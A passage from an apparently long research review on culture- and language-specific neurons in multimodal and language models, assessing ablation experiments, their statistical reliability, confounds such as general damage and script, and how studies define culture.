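| | Raw probability | +1.00 | +0.89 | 24.1% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 | 9.6% | 7.6% |
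| | Deviation from mean | −1.46 | −0.53 | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| | Entropy | −4.43 | −4.44 | 11.4% | 11.3% |
| | Raw probability | −2.50 | −2.74 | 17.8% | 17.7% |

On Qwen, removing a culture's ConAct neurons lowered scores by 5.52 points on that culture and 0.64 on the others. Removing random neurons lowered scores by 0.19 points and changed 4.7% of answers, slightly more answers than removing another culture's ConAct neurons changed. The results for Pangea are similar but weaker, and they aren't quite an independent replication because the two models' language components come from successive versions of the same model family.

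The entropy score shows why the comparison with other cultures is essential. On LLaVA, removing the neurons it selected lowered performance on the target culture by 4.43 points, about as much as removing ConAct's neurons did on Pangea. Testing only the target culture would have made the method look successful, but performance on other cultures also fell, by 4.44 points. On Qwen, removing the entropy neurons had almost no effect on any culture and changed about as many answers as removing random ones.

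One likely reason is that the entropy method's last step, which favours neurons that fire often, selected many of the same neurons for every culture. If the 25 selections were nearly identical, self- and cross-deactivation would give nearly identical results. ConAct avoids this by assigning each neuron to only one culture, but its selections aren't very exclusive either. With 25 cultures, the average culture ranks first for 4% of all neurons. A quota of 1% therefore selects about a quarter of these, probably including many that activate only slightly more for that culture than for the second-ranked one.

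No method isolated cultures well on LLaVA. Deviation from the mean produced the largest difference between own and other cultures, at 0.93 points. LLaVA may not rely on separate neurons for separate cultures, or counting positive activations may fail to find them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How far to trust the differences

The smallest cultures have only 100 test questions, so the result for any one of them is imprecise. Each question contributes −1 to the accuracy change if the model goes from right to wrong, +1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. If $F$ is the flip rate, $d$ the average accuracy change and $N$ the number of questions, the standard error is at most

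$$\mathrm{SE} \le \sqrt{\frac{F - d^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.126 - 0.055^2}{100}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. It is a maximum because some changes are from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy. For a culture with 100 questions, Qwen's average loss of 5.5 points would therefore be only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which isn't enough to say that this culture lost anything.

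The average loss is much more certain. Even if all 25 cultures had only 100 questions each, its standard error would be at most 3.5/√25, or 0.7 points, so a loss of 5.5 points is almost eight standard errors from zero. The evidence that ConAct finds neurons that matter more for their own culture is good across this benchmark, but much weaker for any particular culture. The calculation accounts only for chance in which questions were in the test half, not for how much the selected neurons would change if the researchers had used other questions to find them.

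Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They compared 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affected the answer to a task, then replaced the activations of the top 0.1%. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Results were similar whether the replacement values were zero, an average, or taken from an altered version of the question.

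The ratio between the two effects, about 10 to 1, is close to ConAct's on Qwen (5.52 to 0.64). The effect itself was nearly five times as large, although Han and colleagues intervened on a share of neurons a tenth the size. It probably helped that they selected neurons for their estimated effect rather than their response, and that grammar and arithmetic have less in common than questions about photographs from Ireland and from Kenya. Han and colleagues' test was stricter in one respect, because neurons found with one task had to matter for a different task. Zhao and colleagues tested other questions from the same benchmark, CVQA, so a culture neuron that responds to something peculiar to CVQA would pass their test.

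### When ablation improves the answers

Removing neurons sometimes raised accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy rose when the researchers removed the neurons selected by raw probability, and accuracy for Bulgaria and Amharic-speaking Ethiopia rose when they removed neurons tied to some other cultures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these neurons carry misleading cues, so removing them works like pruning.

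This is plausible but may not be necessary, because a gain of about one point could be chance. By the same calculation as before, the standard error of the raw-probability average is up to 0.8 points. Gains on single questions are also common when the overall effect is a clear loss. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports the numbers of correct answers lost and gained on a reading test in seven languages. After an intervention on the neurons for the language being tested, Llama-3.1-8B lost 612 correct answers and gained 301. On the languages that the intervention did not target, it lost 153 and gained 161. Counts like these allow a direct test of whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. Zhao and colleagues report only the net change and the flip rate.

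Chance is an even bigger problem in the results for separate Indian languages. When the researchers used ConAct to select neurons for each of the six Indian subsets, removing them changed accuracy on the same subset by between −3.0 and +4.0 points. They read the 2.0-point loss for Hindi as relatively strong evidence of specificity, but it amounts to two questions out of 101. The gain for Marathi was four questions, as was the 3.7-point gain on Tamil from removing the neurons found for Urdu. None of these figures is good evidence for or against neurons specific to one subset.

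The effects were somewhat larger among the seven Spanish-speaking countries. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points for Mexico and 5.1 for Chile when the researchers removed each country's own neurons. But the flip rates show a lot of spillover. Removing Chile's neurons changed 12.0% of the answers about Chile, and removing one Spanish-speaking country's neurons often changed 7.5% to 12% of the answers about another. Some spillover also crossed language boundaries, with the removal of Egypt's neurons noticeably affecting answers about Oromo-speaking Ethiopia.

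### Which layers the neurons are in

Zhao and colleagues are not entirely consistent about where the neurons are. In their introduction, they report noticeable concentrations in the middle and late layers. In their results for Qwen, whose 28 layers are numbered from 0, they report clusters in layer 0 and layers 6 to 8, with relatively few neurons deeper in the model. Their summary at the end of the results also refers to early and middle layers.

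Some of the confusion about where models handle culture comes from the choice of score. On Qwen, ConAct selects neurons more evenly across the middle and late layers, while deviation from the mean selects few neurons in layers 15 to 18. On LLaVA, ConAct selects relatively many neurons in layers 0 to 6, while deviation from the mean selects more heavily from layers 15 to 24. If two scores for the same attribute in the same model select neurons in different layers, neither is a good guide to where the model handles culture.

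The layer counts also show only where the selected neurons are, not which of them caused the loss in accuracy. The researchers removed the neurons from all layers at once, so most of the 5.52-point loss could have come from a few hundred neurons in one part of the model. Removing the selected neurons from one group of layers at a time would test this.

The random comparison has a related weakness. Zhao and colleagues drew their random neurons evenly from all layers, once for each model, and used the same draw for every culture. If the culture neurons are concentrated in layers where removing any neurons does more harm, they will look more important than the random ones even if they have nothing to do with culture. Drawing random neurons from the same layers in the same numbers would fix this.

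### General damage

Ablation can damage a model so broadly that we can learn little about the target from a loss on it. An extreme example comes from *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned six models on English, Chinese and French, used gradients to estimate the importance of each weight, and zeroed the top 1% of the weights that mattered for all three languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. That is far worse than guessing evenly among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 150,000.

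Cui and colleagues tested whether these weights help the model represent language in a way that resembles the brain. They used each model's internal vectors to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. After the ablation, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%. But a model this badly damaged would probably be worse at predicting almost anything. The researchers acknowledge this and note that a comparison with random ablation doesn't fully resolve the problem. Random ablation that leaves the model mostly intact can't show what equally severe damage of another kind would do. Their results for weights important to only one language are easier to interpret, because the models still worked overall and predictions worsened most for native speakers of that language.

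Mild general damage can also look like a specific effect. Suppose a model chooses most of its answers about Rwanda by a narrow margin over one alternative, and most of its answers about Brazil by a wide margin. Anything that makes the model slightly worse at reading photographs will change more answers about Rwanda. A researcher testing "Rwanda neurons" could mistake this for evidence that the neurons are specific to Rwanda.

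The full grid of 25 neuron sets and 25 cultures protects the averages in Zhao and colleagues' study against most of this. Suppose the effect of removing culture $i$'s neurons on questions about culture $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij} = r_i + c_j + s_{ij}$$

where $r_i$ is the harm those neurons do to everything, $c_j$ is how easily questions about culture $j$ are upset, and $s_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to the combination. Every neuron set and every culture counts equally in the self-deactivation average and in the cross-deactivation average, so $r$ and $c$ cancel when one is subtracted from the other. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for the average gap of 4.88 points on Qwen. It could still contribute if the effects multiply instead of adding, and if the most harmful neuron sets happen to belong to the most easily upset cultures. A claim about the Rwanda neurons alone does not have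 this protection.

Cui and colleagues propose a dose-response test, which varies the share of neurons removed. If removing 0.25%, 0.5% and then 1% of neurons steadily lowers accuracy on the target while other abilities stay level, the effect is probably specific to the target. If accuracy on the target falls only once other abilities decline too, the effect probably isn't specific. Zhao and colleagues used only the 1% setting.

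Researchers can also turn components up. If switching a component off weakened an effect only by damaging the model in general, turning it up should not strengthen that effect. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) applies this test to attention heads instead of neurons. In four of eight models, switching off the chosen heads weakened the effect under study, cultural "binding", by 12% to 23%, while doubling or tripling their output strengthened it by 5% to 11%. But in both Llama models, tripling the output sharply weakened binding. The researchers also switched off random heads from the same layers, 100 times for each of four models, and none of the 400 draws changed binding as much as switching off the chosen heads did.

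Another remedy is to compare ablations that do equal overall damage. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, did this with five models of about a billion parameters. They zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one component of one layer, and had another language model check the outputs for 21 symptoms from a test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to attention and to MLP blocks produced at least one symptom about equally often (in 56.8% and 59.4% of responses), but the mix of symptoms differed. MLP damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, and attention damage to more problems with fluency and word form. The difference remained when the researchers compared only ablations with a similar total number of symptoms, so severity alone doesn't explain it.

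For culture neurons, a matched test might remove random neurons until scores on questions about other cultures fell by 0.64 points, the average loss from removing ConAct neurons on Qwen, and then check whether scores for the target culture fell much more. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* instead matches the size of the change to the neurons. The researchers replaced each language neuron's activation with its average over other languages, then shifted random neurons in the same layers by an equivalent amount, measured in standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the language neurons roughly tripled perplexity on the target language, while changing the random neurons raised it by about 1% on both the target language and the others.

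The simplest remedy is to test abilities that have nothing to do with the attribute. This is necessary even when the ablated set is small, because Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* that removing a few neurons can severely damage a model's general abilities. They looked for neurons that were highly active on each of four very different prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90, or 0.0072% of the total under a broad definition that includes attention components. Zeroing them reduced accuracy to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual reasoning, while zeroing 90 random neurons lowered accuracy by at most about two points. Replacing the activations of the 90 with their average values was just as destructive.

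ConAct probably avoids most neurons of this kind, because a neuron that is active on every text rarely favours one culture by much. Raw probability does not filter them out in this way. Zhao and colleagues report that the ablated models still mostly answered in the required format, which rules out a collapse like this one. But they tested other abilities only with more CVQA questions, so they could have missed a moderate loss in arithmetic or reading.

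Research on hallucination neurons shows what can happen without a capability check. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined these neurons in two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. In one version, they selected nine of 348,160 neurons. Zeroing those nine lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. They interpret this small but statistically significant drop as support for the original causal claim.

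That interpretation is doubtful because removing neurons that cause hallucination should make answers more accurate, and here it made them less accurate. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%, and the other model lost accuracy under both changes on a biomedical test. One would expect these results from disturbing neurons that are useful for answering questions in general. The random comparison also seems less reassuring than Cavus and colleagues suggest. They report 0.482 for random neurons from the same layers. If this is an accuracy, like the figures beside it, removing random neurons caused more than half as much loss on trivia questions as removing the selected ones. They did not test whether the models kept their other abilities, which they name as the most important follow-up.

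### Relying on a neuron and storing information in it

Even if all four premises hold, other neurons may serve the same function. Cavus and colleagues found that the activations of 19 of 22 hallucination neurons correlated above 0.7 with those of neurons outside the selected set. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the sets overlapped only moderately. The classifier seems to have picked representatives from groups of similar neurons, and would have picked others given a slightly different sample. An ablation can show that a set of neurons matters without showing that it is the only such set or the best one.

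Duplication also makes negative results hard to interpret. If removing a neuron changes nothing, the neuron may be irrelevant, or the rest of the model may compensate for its loss. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that zeroing hallucination neurons did nothing because many other neurons carry the same tendency. Similarly, Roll and colleagues found that damaging one layer caused many symptoms in models with a billion parameters but none they could detect at 7 billion, where symptoms appeared only after they damaged several layers at once.

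A model's reliance on certain neurons also doesn't show that they store what it loses without them. An early neuron might respond to an image of an Indian festival and pass on a signal that later layers need to retrieve the right fact about tilgul. Without that neuron, the model would fail to answer correctly, even though the fact was still intact elsewhere. Roll and colleagues add that zeroing weights can put a model into states that never arose in training, so they treat ablation as a controlled stress test that doesn't reveal what a component normally does. The Qwen result supports the claim that the model answers questions about a culture less accurately without its culture neurons, but not that those neurons contain its knowledge of that culture.

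## Language-specific neurons

Language is easier to study than culture because it shows in nearly every token and text is plentiful. Researchers have also tested the entropy score and related scores more on language than on any other attribute, so the method has had its best chance to succeed here.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Tang and colleagues worked mainly with three sizes of LLaMA-2, which Meta trained almost entirely on English, and with BLOOM, which was trained on substantial data in more languages. They studied English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, but left out Japanese for BLOOM. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they kept 1% of neurons, or about 23,000. English had only 836 of these, while each of the other six languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,200, counting shared neurons more than once.

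The neurons were concentrated at the two ends of the model. The second layer alone had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and each of the last four had more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert every language into a shared internal form and the last layers convert that form into the words of one language. They show that the model's internal vectors for translations of the same question grow more alike over the early layers and less alike towards the end. This fits their explanation, but it shows only that vector similarity and neuron counts change in related ways across the layers.

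Zeroing a language's neurons raised perplexity mostly on that language. The team also had the 70-billion-parameter model answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the lowest score after removing another language's neurons.

| Language of the question | Intact model | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Most harmful other set off |
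|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Removing a language's own neurons lowered the score by 1.39 points on average. Removing another language's neurons lowered it by 0.63, and the score fell in all 30 combinations. On this test, the neurons therefore mattered about twice as much for their own language. But the name "French neurons" overstates how specific they are to French, because removing them hurts Spanish almost as much as removing the Spanish neurons does.

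When asked in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Everest, the model without its Chinese neurons still wrote as a proud climber at the top, but it used Traditional characters and mixed in an English sentence and stray Latin letters. The content of this damaged answer seems to have survived better than its form.

Kojima and colleagues found the same concentration in the first and last layers in eight models from the XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 families. In the smallest XGLM model, every pair of languages shared less than 5% of their 2,000 neurons. This low overlap is partly a result of the scoring method. A neuron that responds equally to French and Spanish ranks texts in both languages at the top, so its average precision for either is only about 0.5, and it will probably be passed over for a neuron that responds to only one of them. Tang and colleagues used the entropy score,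 which allows languages to share neurons, and found that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons coincided.

The two-ended pattern does not hold for all language models. Gurgurov and colleagues found most language neurons of Llama-3.1-8B in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with only small early peaks, and found late concentrations in three other recent models. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) also reports a concentration in the final layers and links it to instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Gurgurov and colleagues used a version of Llama-3.1-8B without it. They suggest architecture or the mix of training data as the cause, and nobody seems to have separated the effects of the two.

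### Changing the language of the answer

If these neurons help determine which language a model writes, increasing their activation should change the language of its answers. Tang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2, which often replies in the wrong language, by raising each neuron to its average activation for the language of the question. This mostly fixed the problem, increasing the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. Quality scores changed much less, rising from 4.16 to 4.28 for Indonesian and falling from 3.70 to 3.57 for Vietnamese.

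Kojima and colleagues fixed a language's 2,000 neurons at their median values for that language and had the model generate text from an empty prompt. In the smallest XGLM, the share of texts in German rose from 0% to 95%. The effect was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the share of texts in the target language rose from 14.5% to 35.7%, averaged over six languages.

In their translation test, forcing the German neurons partly made up for a missing instruction, but it worked less well than naming German in the prompt. When the prompt asked Llama 2 to translate an English sentence "into a target language" without naming one, forcing these neurons raised the share of German output from 0 to 66% and the BLEU score from 2.6 to 17.7. When the prompt named German, the model wrote German 96% of the time and scored 32.8 without any forcing. Forcing the neurons as well lowered the score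 to 24.4.

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with six newer models and 18 languages. When the prompt named no language, SeaLLMs-v3-7B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, scored 0.3 BLEU translating English into French, and amplifying its French neurons raised the score to 25.0. When the prompt named French, amplification lowered the score from 30.5 to 29.1.

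The same study reports that amplification steers the model towards the target language with over 90% success on average. The researchers used factual questions and compared the probabilities of the answer in the prompt's language and in the target language. They counted any shift in relative probability towards the target language as a success, however small, so a success does not necessarily mean that the model switched languages.

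In a harder test, Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each of 21 languages and tried to make it answer in each of the others. Their method, "language arithmetics", sets the activations of the unwanted language's neurons to zero and adds the target language's average activations to the current activations of its neurons. At best this worked 55.4% of the time. Adding without zeroing worked 43.3% of the time, and replacing the target neurons' activations instead of adding to them worked 42.8% of the time, even with the unwanted language's neurons set to zero. The model was easiest to steer into well-resourced languages such as Chinese, Korean and German.

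When the team switched off the English neurons and asked 70 English questions, the model answered only a few in Spanish, French or Russian. Also switching off the neurons for French and then other languages pushed more answers into Russian, Arabic and Chinese, but some were still in English. The entropy score may have missed many of the neurons that make the model write English.

### Little gain in ability

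Making a model reason better in Urdu is more useful than making it write Urdu, but the results here are weak. Rahmanisa and colleagues tested their models on regional knowledge and two kinds of commonsense reasoning. Amplifying a language's own neurons changed a model's average accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 points. On the two reasoning tests, amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points.

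Mondal and colleagues studied cross-lingual transfer, in which a model learns a task in one language and performs it in another. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples, then tested them in other languages while setting the neurons of the test language to typical or high values. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the neurons at their average values, Llama 3.1's accuracy went from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. On a task that involved answering questions about a passage, the share of Chinese answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell from 56% to 10%.

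Training the neurons did no better. Mondal and colleagues trained the attention layers and, in the MLP blocks, only the English neurons, the neurons of the test language, or both. Accuracy barely changed in any version. Training randomly chosen neurons instead gave similar results, which suggests that the learning took place in the attention layers.

Mondal and colleagues also conclude that zeroing language neurons raises perplexity but does little harm to task performance. Their figures support this only for the sentence-pair task, where Llama 3.1 lost between 0.6 and 1.5 points. On the passage task, zeroing the neurons chosen by entropy cut Llama 3.1's exact matches from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. Mistral Nemo lost even more. One difference is that the sentence-pair task requires only a choice among three labels, while the passage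 task requires an answer in the language. The losses are consistent with these neurons mainly helping the model produce text.

But some understanding evidently depends on these neurons too. The reading test in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, described earlier, only requires the model to pick an option, yet Llama-3.1-8B did worse in the language whose neurons the researchers had altered. On school mathematics problems, the same intervention lowered its score by 9.4 points in that language, compared with 0.2 in other languages.

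Gurgurov and colleagues disagree with Mondal and colleagues about transfer. They saw improvements of up to 10–20% on translation, question answering and reading tasks, mostly within a language family, alongside many neutral results. They attribute the improvements to testing a wider range of languages, adding to activations instead of overwriting them, and not training the model on the tasks. The last difference may matter most, because a model that hasn't been trained on a task can lose points by answering in the wrong language. Adjusting language neurons can correct that without improving its ability to do the task.

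### Language or script

A neuron that fires on Hindi text might respond to Hindi, or it might respond to Devanagari, the script of nearly all the Hindi it has processed. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated the two by rewriting the same sentences in Latin letters, with and without accent marks. They used the entropy score to select neurons for each version and compared the sets by their Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

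$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity between the neurons selected for the native and romanised versions of a language was typically below 0.3. The neurons selected for romanised text also had near-zero similarity to the English neurons. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the selection much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Thai and Korean, the similarity between normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7. The neurons seem to depend heavily on how words are written and little on grammar that relies on word order.

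The similarity could be low because the models are unfamiliar with romanised text. Verma and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which translate romanised text fairly well, and the similarity stayed low.

They describe the native and romanised sets as "near-disjoint", which is too strong at the upper end of their range. Two sets of equal size with a similarity of 0.3 share 46% of their neurons. A probe could also predict a language's family, syntax and sound system better from the shared neurons than from neurons selected for only one script. So the models have neurons that follow a language across scripts, even if most of the neurons selected by the entropy score do not.

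Verma and colleagues also conclude that generation depends most on neurons that are still selected when the surface of the text changes. Only the word-order experiment supports this. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the neurons selected for both normal and shuffled Hindi multiplied perplexity by 2.79, compared with 1.08 for those selected only for normal Hindi.

The romanisation experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers set English neurons to their average values from Hindi, and Hindi neurons to their average values from English. This changed perplexity by about 5% when applied to neurons that both scripts share. When applied to neurons found only with the native script, it multiplied perplexity by 1.50 for English and made the model switch from Hindi to fluent English. A simpler explanation for both experiments is that the neurons that matter most respond to particular written tokens, since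 shuffling preserves those tokens and romanising replaces them.

On that reading, "script" is slightly inaccurate, because French, Vietnamese and Indonesian all use the Latin alphabet and models have separate neurons for them. Romanising a text changes both its letters and its tokens, so the experiment can't show which of the two the neurons respond to. Serbian would be a fairer test than machine-romanised Chinese, because people routinely write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters and a model will have seen plenty of text in each.

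Script helps explain some earlier results. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, but only 269 for French. The languages with non-Latin scripts shared few neurons with the rest. In the same model, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* assigns 93% of the Chinese neurons to groups of languages, most often the pair of Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters.

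### Seventeen models, two languages

Most of these studies cover a few models each. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran the same test on 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons for Chinese and for English by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient, which estimates how much the neuron affects the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity). Then they zeroed the top neurons and measured the loss on held-out sentences.

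In all 17 models, removing the Chinese neurons hurt performance in Chinese significantly more than in English. Removing the English neurons hurt performance in English significantly more than in Chinese in only five models, and in the other 12 the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

It would be a mistake to infer that models have Chinese neurons but no English ones. In the additive model used earlier for cultures, with $c$ for how easily each language is upset, $s$ for the specific effects, and $Z$ and $E$ for the Chinese and English neuron sets, the two differences that Wu and colleagues measured are

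$$D_{\text{zh}} = (c_{\text{zh}} - c_{\text{en}}) + (s_{Z,\text{zh}} - s_{Z,\text{en}})$$

$$D_{\text{en}} = -(c_{\text{zh}} - c_{\text{en}}) + (s_{E,\text{en}} - s_{E,\text{zh}})$$

If Chinese is easier to disrupt than English, the Chinese result looks stronger than it should and the English result looks weaker by the same amount, $c$. The pattern across model families fits this explanation. The seven Qwen models, whose developers trained them heavily on Chinese, have the seven smallest Chinese effects, between 1.0 and 3.3, while the other ten models range from 4.6 to 9.8. Adding the Chinese and English differences cancels $c$, and the sum was significantly positive in every model.

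The results also depend on how the neurons are chosen. In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they fire instead of by estimated effect. With this ranking, English became significant in seven models, and the number where Chinese was significant dropped to seven. They take this as a sign that strong activity is not the same as importance. *CRANE* (2026) makes this distinction part of its definition by counting a set of neurons as language-specific only if intervening on it harms the target language disproportionately.

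English is also difficult for other methods. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that removing English features found with a sparse autoencoder in Llama 3.1 8B barely changed the loss on English, although the same operation worked for other languages. In that model, the entropy score assigned only 61 neurons to English, and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* found no measurable damage from altering them. But altering the English neurons found by that paper's own overlap method more than quadrupled perplexity on English.

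Many of those are the neurons described earlier that are mostly inactive on English. Zeroing them does almost nothing, and multiplying their activations by a gradient gives small numbers, so the 17-model test could easily have missed them. Their effect appeared only when the researchers raised their activations to the values they have in other languages, so a model may write English partly because these neurons stay inactive. In attempts to switch the model out of English, changing the English neurons with negative average activations produced the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 1% for the 61 neurons chosen by entropy.

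Wu and colleagues claim only that some language-specific structure can be localised in most models. The positive sum in all 17 models supports this, as do ablations by Tang and colleagues and others using different models and scores. Which language stands out, and how clearly, depends on how the researcher measures importance. The audit also used only 12 held-out sentences per language, so its null results for English are weak evidence that English-specific structure is absent. Chinese and English also differ in script, so even the positive result might reflect the script more than the language.

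## Separating culture from language

Iranians write about Iranian food, poetry and family life mostly in Persian, so a neuron that fires on texts about Iranian culture may be responding to the language. Models have neurons that respond more strongly to particular languages, so anyone looking for culture neurons has to rule this explanation out.

Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the share of tokens on which neuron $n$ fires depends on a text's language $l$ and on the culture $c$ it concerns:

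$$P_n(l,c) = \mu + \lambda_l + \kappa_c + \gamma_{lc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the neuron's overall rate, $\lambda_l$ is the effect of the language, $\kappa_c$ is the effect of the culture, and $\gamma_{lc}$ is any additional effect of combining the two. If all the texts about Iran are in Persian, a researcher can measure only the sum of the last three terms. To separate the terms, the researcher needs texts whose language and culture don't match, such as English questions about Iran or Persian questions about the United States.

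### What researchers count as a culture

To label texts by culture, researchers need a working definition of culture, and most choose one that is easy to apply. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) reviewed 90 studies and found that 37 used a region as a stand-in for culture, 35 used a language, and 17 used both. A study that uses language as a stand-in for culture can't show whether a model separates the two.

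Zhao and colleagues treated each country-language pair in their benchmark as a culture. Brazil with Portuguese is a reasonable pair, but the benchmark also pairs France with Breton, which few French people speak. Even a well-chosen pair misses cultural differences within a country. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) surveyed 57 papers on culture and language technology. Of these, 36% used nationality to mark cultural boundaries, and 28% acknowledged that their proxy for culture was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

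Other studies define a culture by its values, often using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about family, religion and politics. The answers are easy to compare, but they leave out what people eat, celebrate and know. This approach can also hide disagreement within a country. When Yamamoto and colleagues test a model on survey values, for example, they score it against each country's majority answer.

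BLEnD, a benchmark used in several neuron studies, covers everyday knowledge in 16 countries and regions, such as the most popular sports team or a common children's snack. A model could answer such questions about Iran without knowing what is polite there. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) focuses on manners instead, using 9,261 short situations created from written profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present, and the expected answer for Indonesia is to set it aside and open it later.

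Zhou and colleagues argue that systems which build lists of norms by collecting statements of the form "in this group, people believe this" from online text mainly learn stereotypes, because the text records what people say about a group. In *CultureMINE*, a survey of more than 375 papers, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) found that dataset builders rely more on coarse stand-ins for culture than on frameworks from social science.

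How a study defines culture affects which neurons it finds. A neuron that responds to the names of dishes could look cultural on BLEnD and irrelevant on the World Values Survey, so the term "Iranian neurons" can mean different things in different studies.

### Subtracting the language neurons

Namazifard and Galke tried to isolate culture neurons using texts in each culture's own language. They built MUREL, a corpus of 85.2 million tokens, from 69 existing datasets. It covers six cultures, which they label by language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The amount of text per culture ranges from 10.8 million tokens for Persian to 19.9 million for German. The datasets include proverbs, poems, fairy tales, moral judgements and survey statements, but also dialects, slang, polite phrasing and ways of refusing a request.

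They then applied the entropy score twice, keeping the lowest 1% of neurons each time. Running it on Wikipedia gave them a set of language neurons $\mathbb{L}_k$ for each language $k$. Running it on MUREL, as CAPE, gave them a set of culture neurons $\mathbb{C}_m$ for each culture $m$. Finally, they removed from each culture's set the neurons that also belonged to its language:

$$\mathbb{P}_m = \mathbb{C}_m \setminus \mathbb{L}_k$$

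They call the remaining neurons "pure" culture neurons. The pure Persian neurons, for instance, are those that the score selected for Persian on MUREL but not on Wikipedia.

They did this for Llama-2-7b, Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen2.5-7b and Gemma-3-12b. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure. Most were in the upper layers. Llama-2-7b, which they included as a mainly English model, also had a second group near the bottom.

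The researchers tested the neurons by setting them to zero and measuring perplexity on 100,000 held-out tokens per culture. In Llama-3.1-8b, removing a culture's neurons raised perplexity on that culture's texts more than removing any other group they tried. Removing only the pure neurons produced about 76.3% of that increase. Perplexity on other cultures' texts changed little, and removing equal numbers of random neurons had a negligible effect. The other three models showed much the same pattern.

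Namazifard and Galke concluded that models encode cultures in distinct groups of neurons, which researchers can alter independently of the language neurons. They weakened this to "largely independently" in the abstract of the version they published in December 2025.

The researchers seem to have searched less than a fifth of Qwen's neurons. They list 100,352, which is 3,584 in each of 28 layers. But 3,584 is the length of the residual stream vector, and the hidden layer of each MLP block has 18,944 neurons.

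### What the subtraction leaves behind

All of these results could also arise if the pure neurons were language neurons that the Wikipedia selection had missed. Removing more Persian-language neurons would raise perplexity on Persian texts, spare Danish ones, and do more harm than removing random neurons. The held-out texts can't separate the two explanations because they pair each culture with its language, just as the texts used for selection do. Three kinds of test text would show the difference:

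| Test text | Harm expected if the neurons respond to the Persian language | Harm expected if they respond to Iranian culture |
|---|---|---|
| Persian text about Iranian life | Yes | Yes |
| Persian text about chemistry | Yes | No |
| English text about Iranian life | No | Yes |

MUREL provides only the kind in the top row. Two other results also fit the language explanation. The pure neurons are concentrated in the same layers as the language neurons, and Persian and Danish, which have more culture neurons than English, also have more language neurons.

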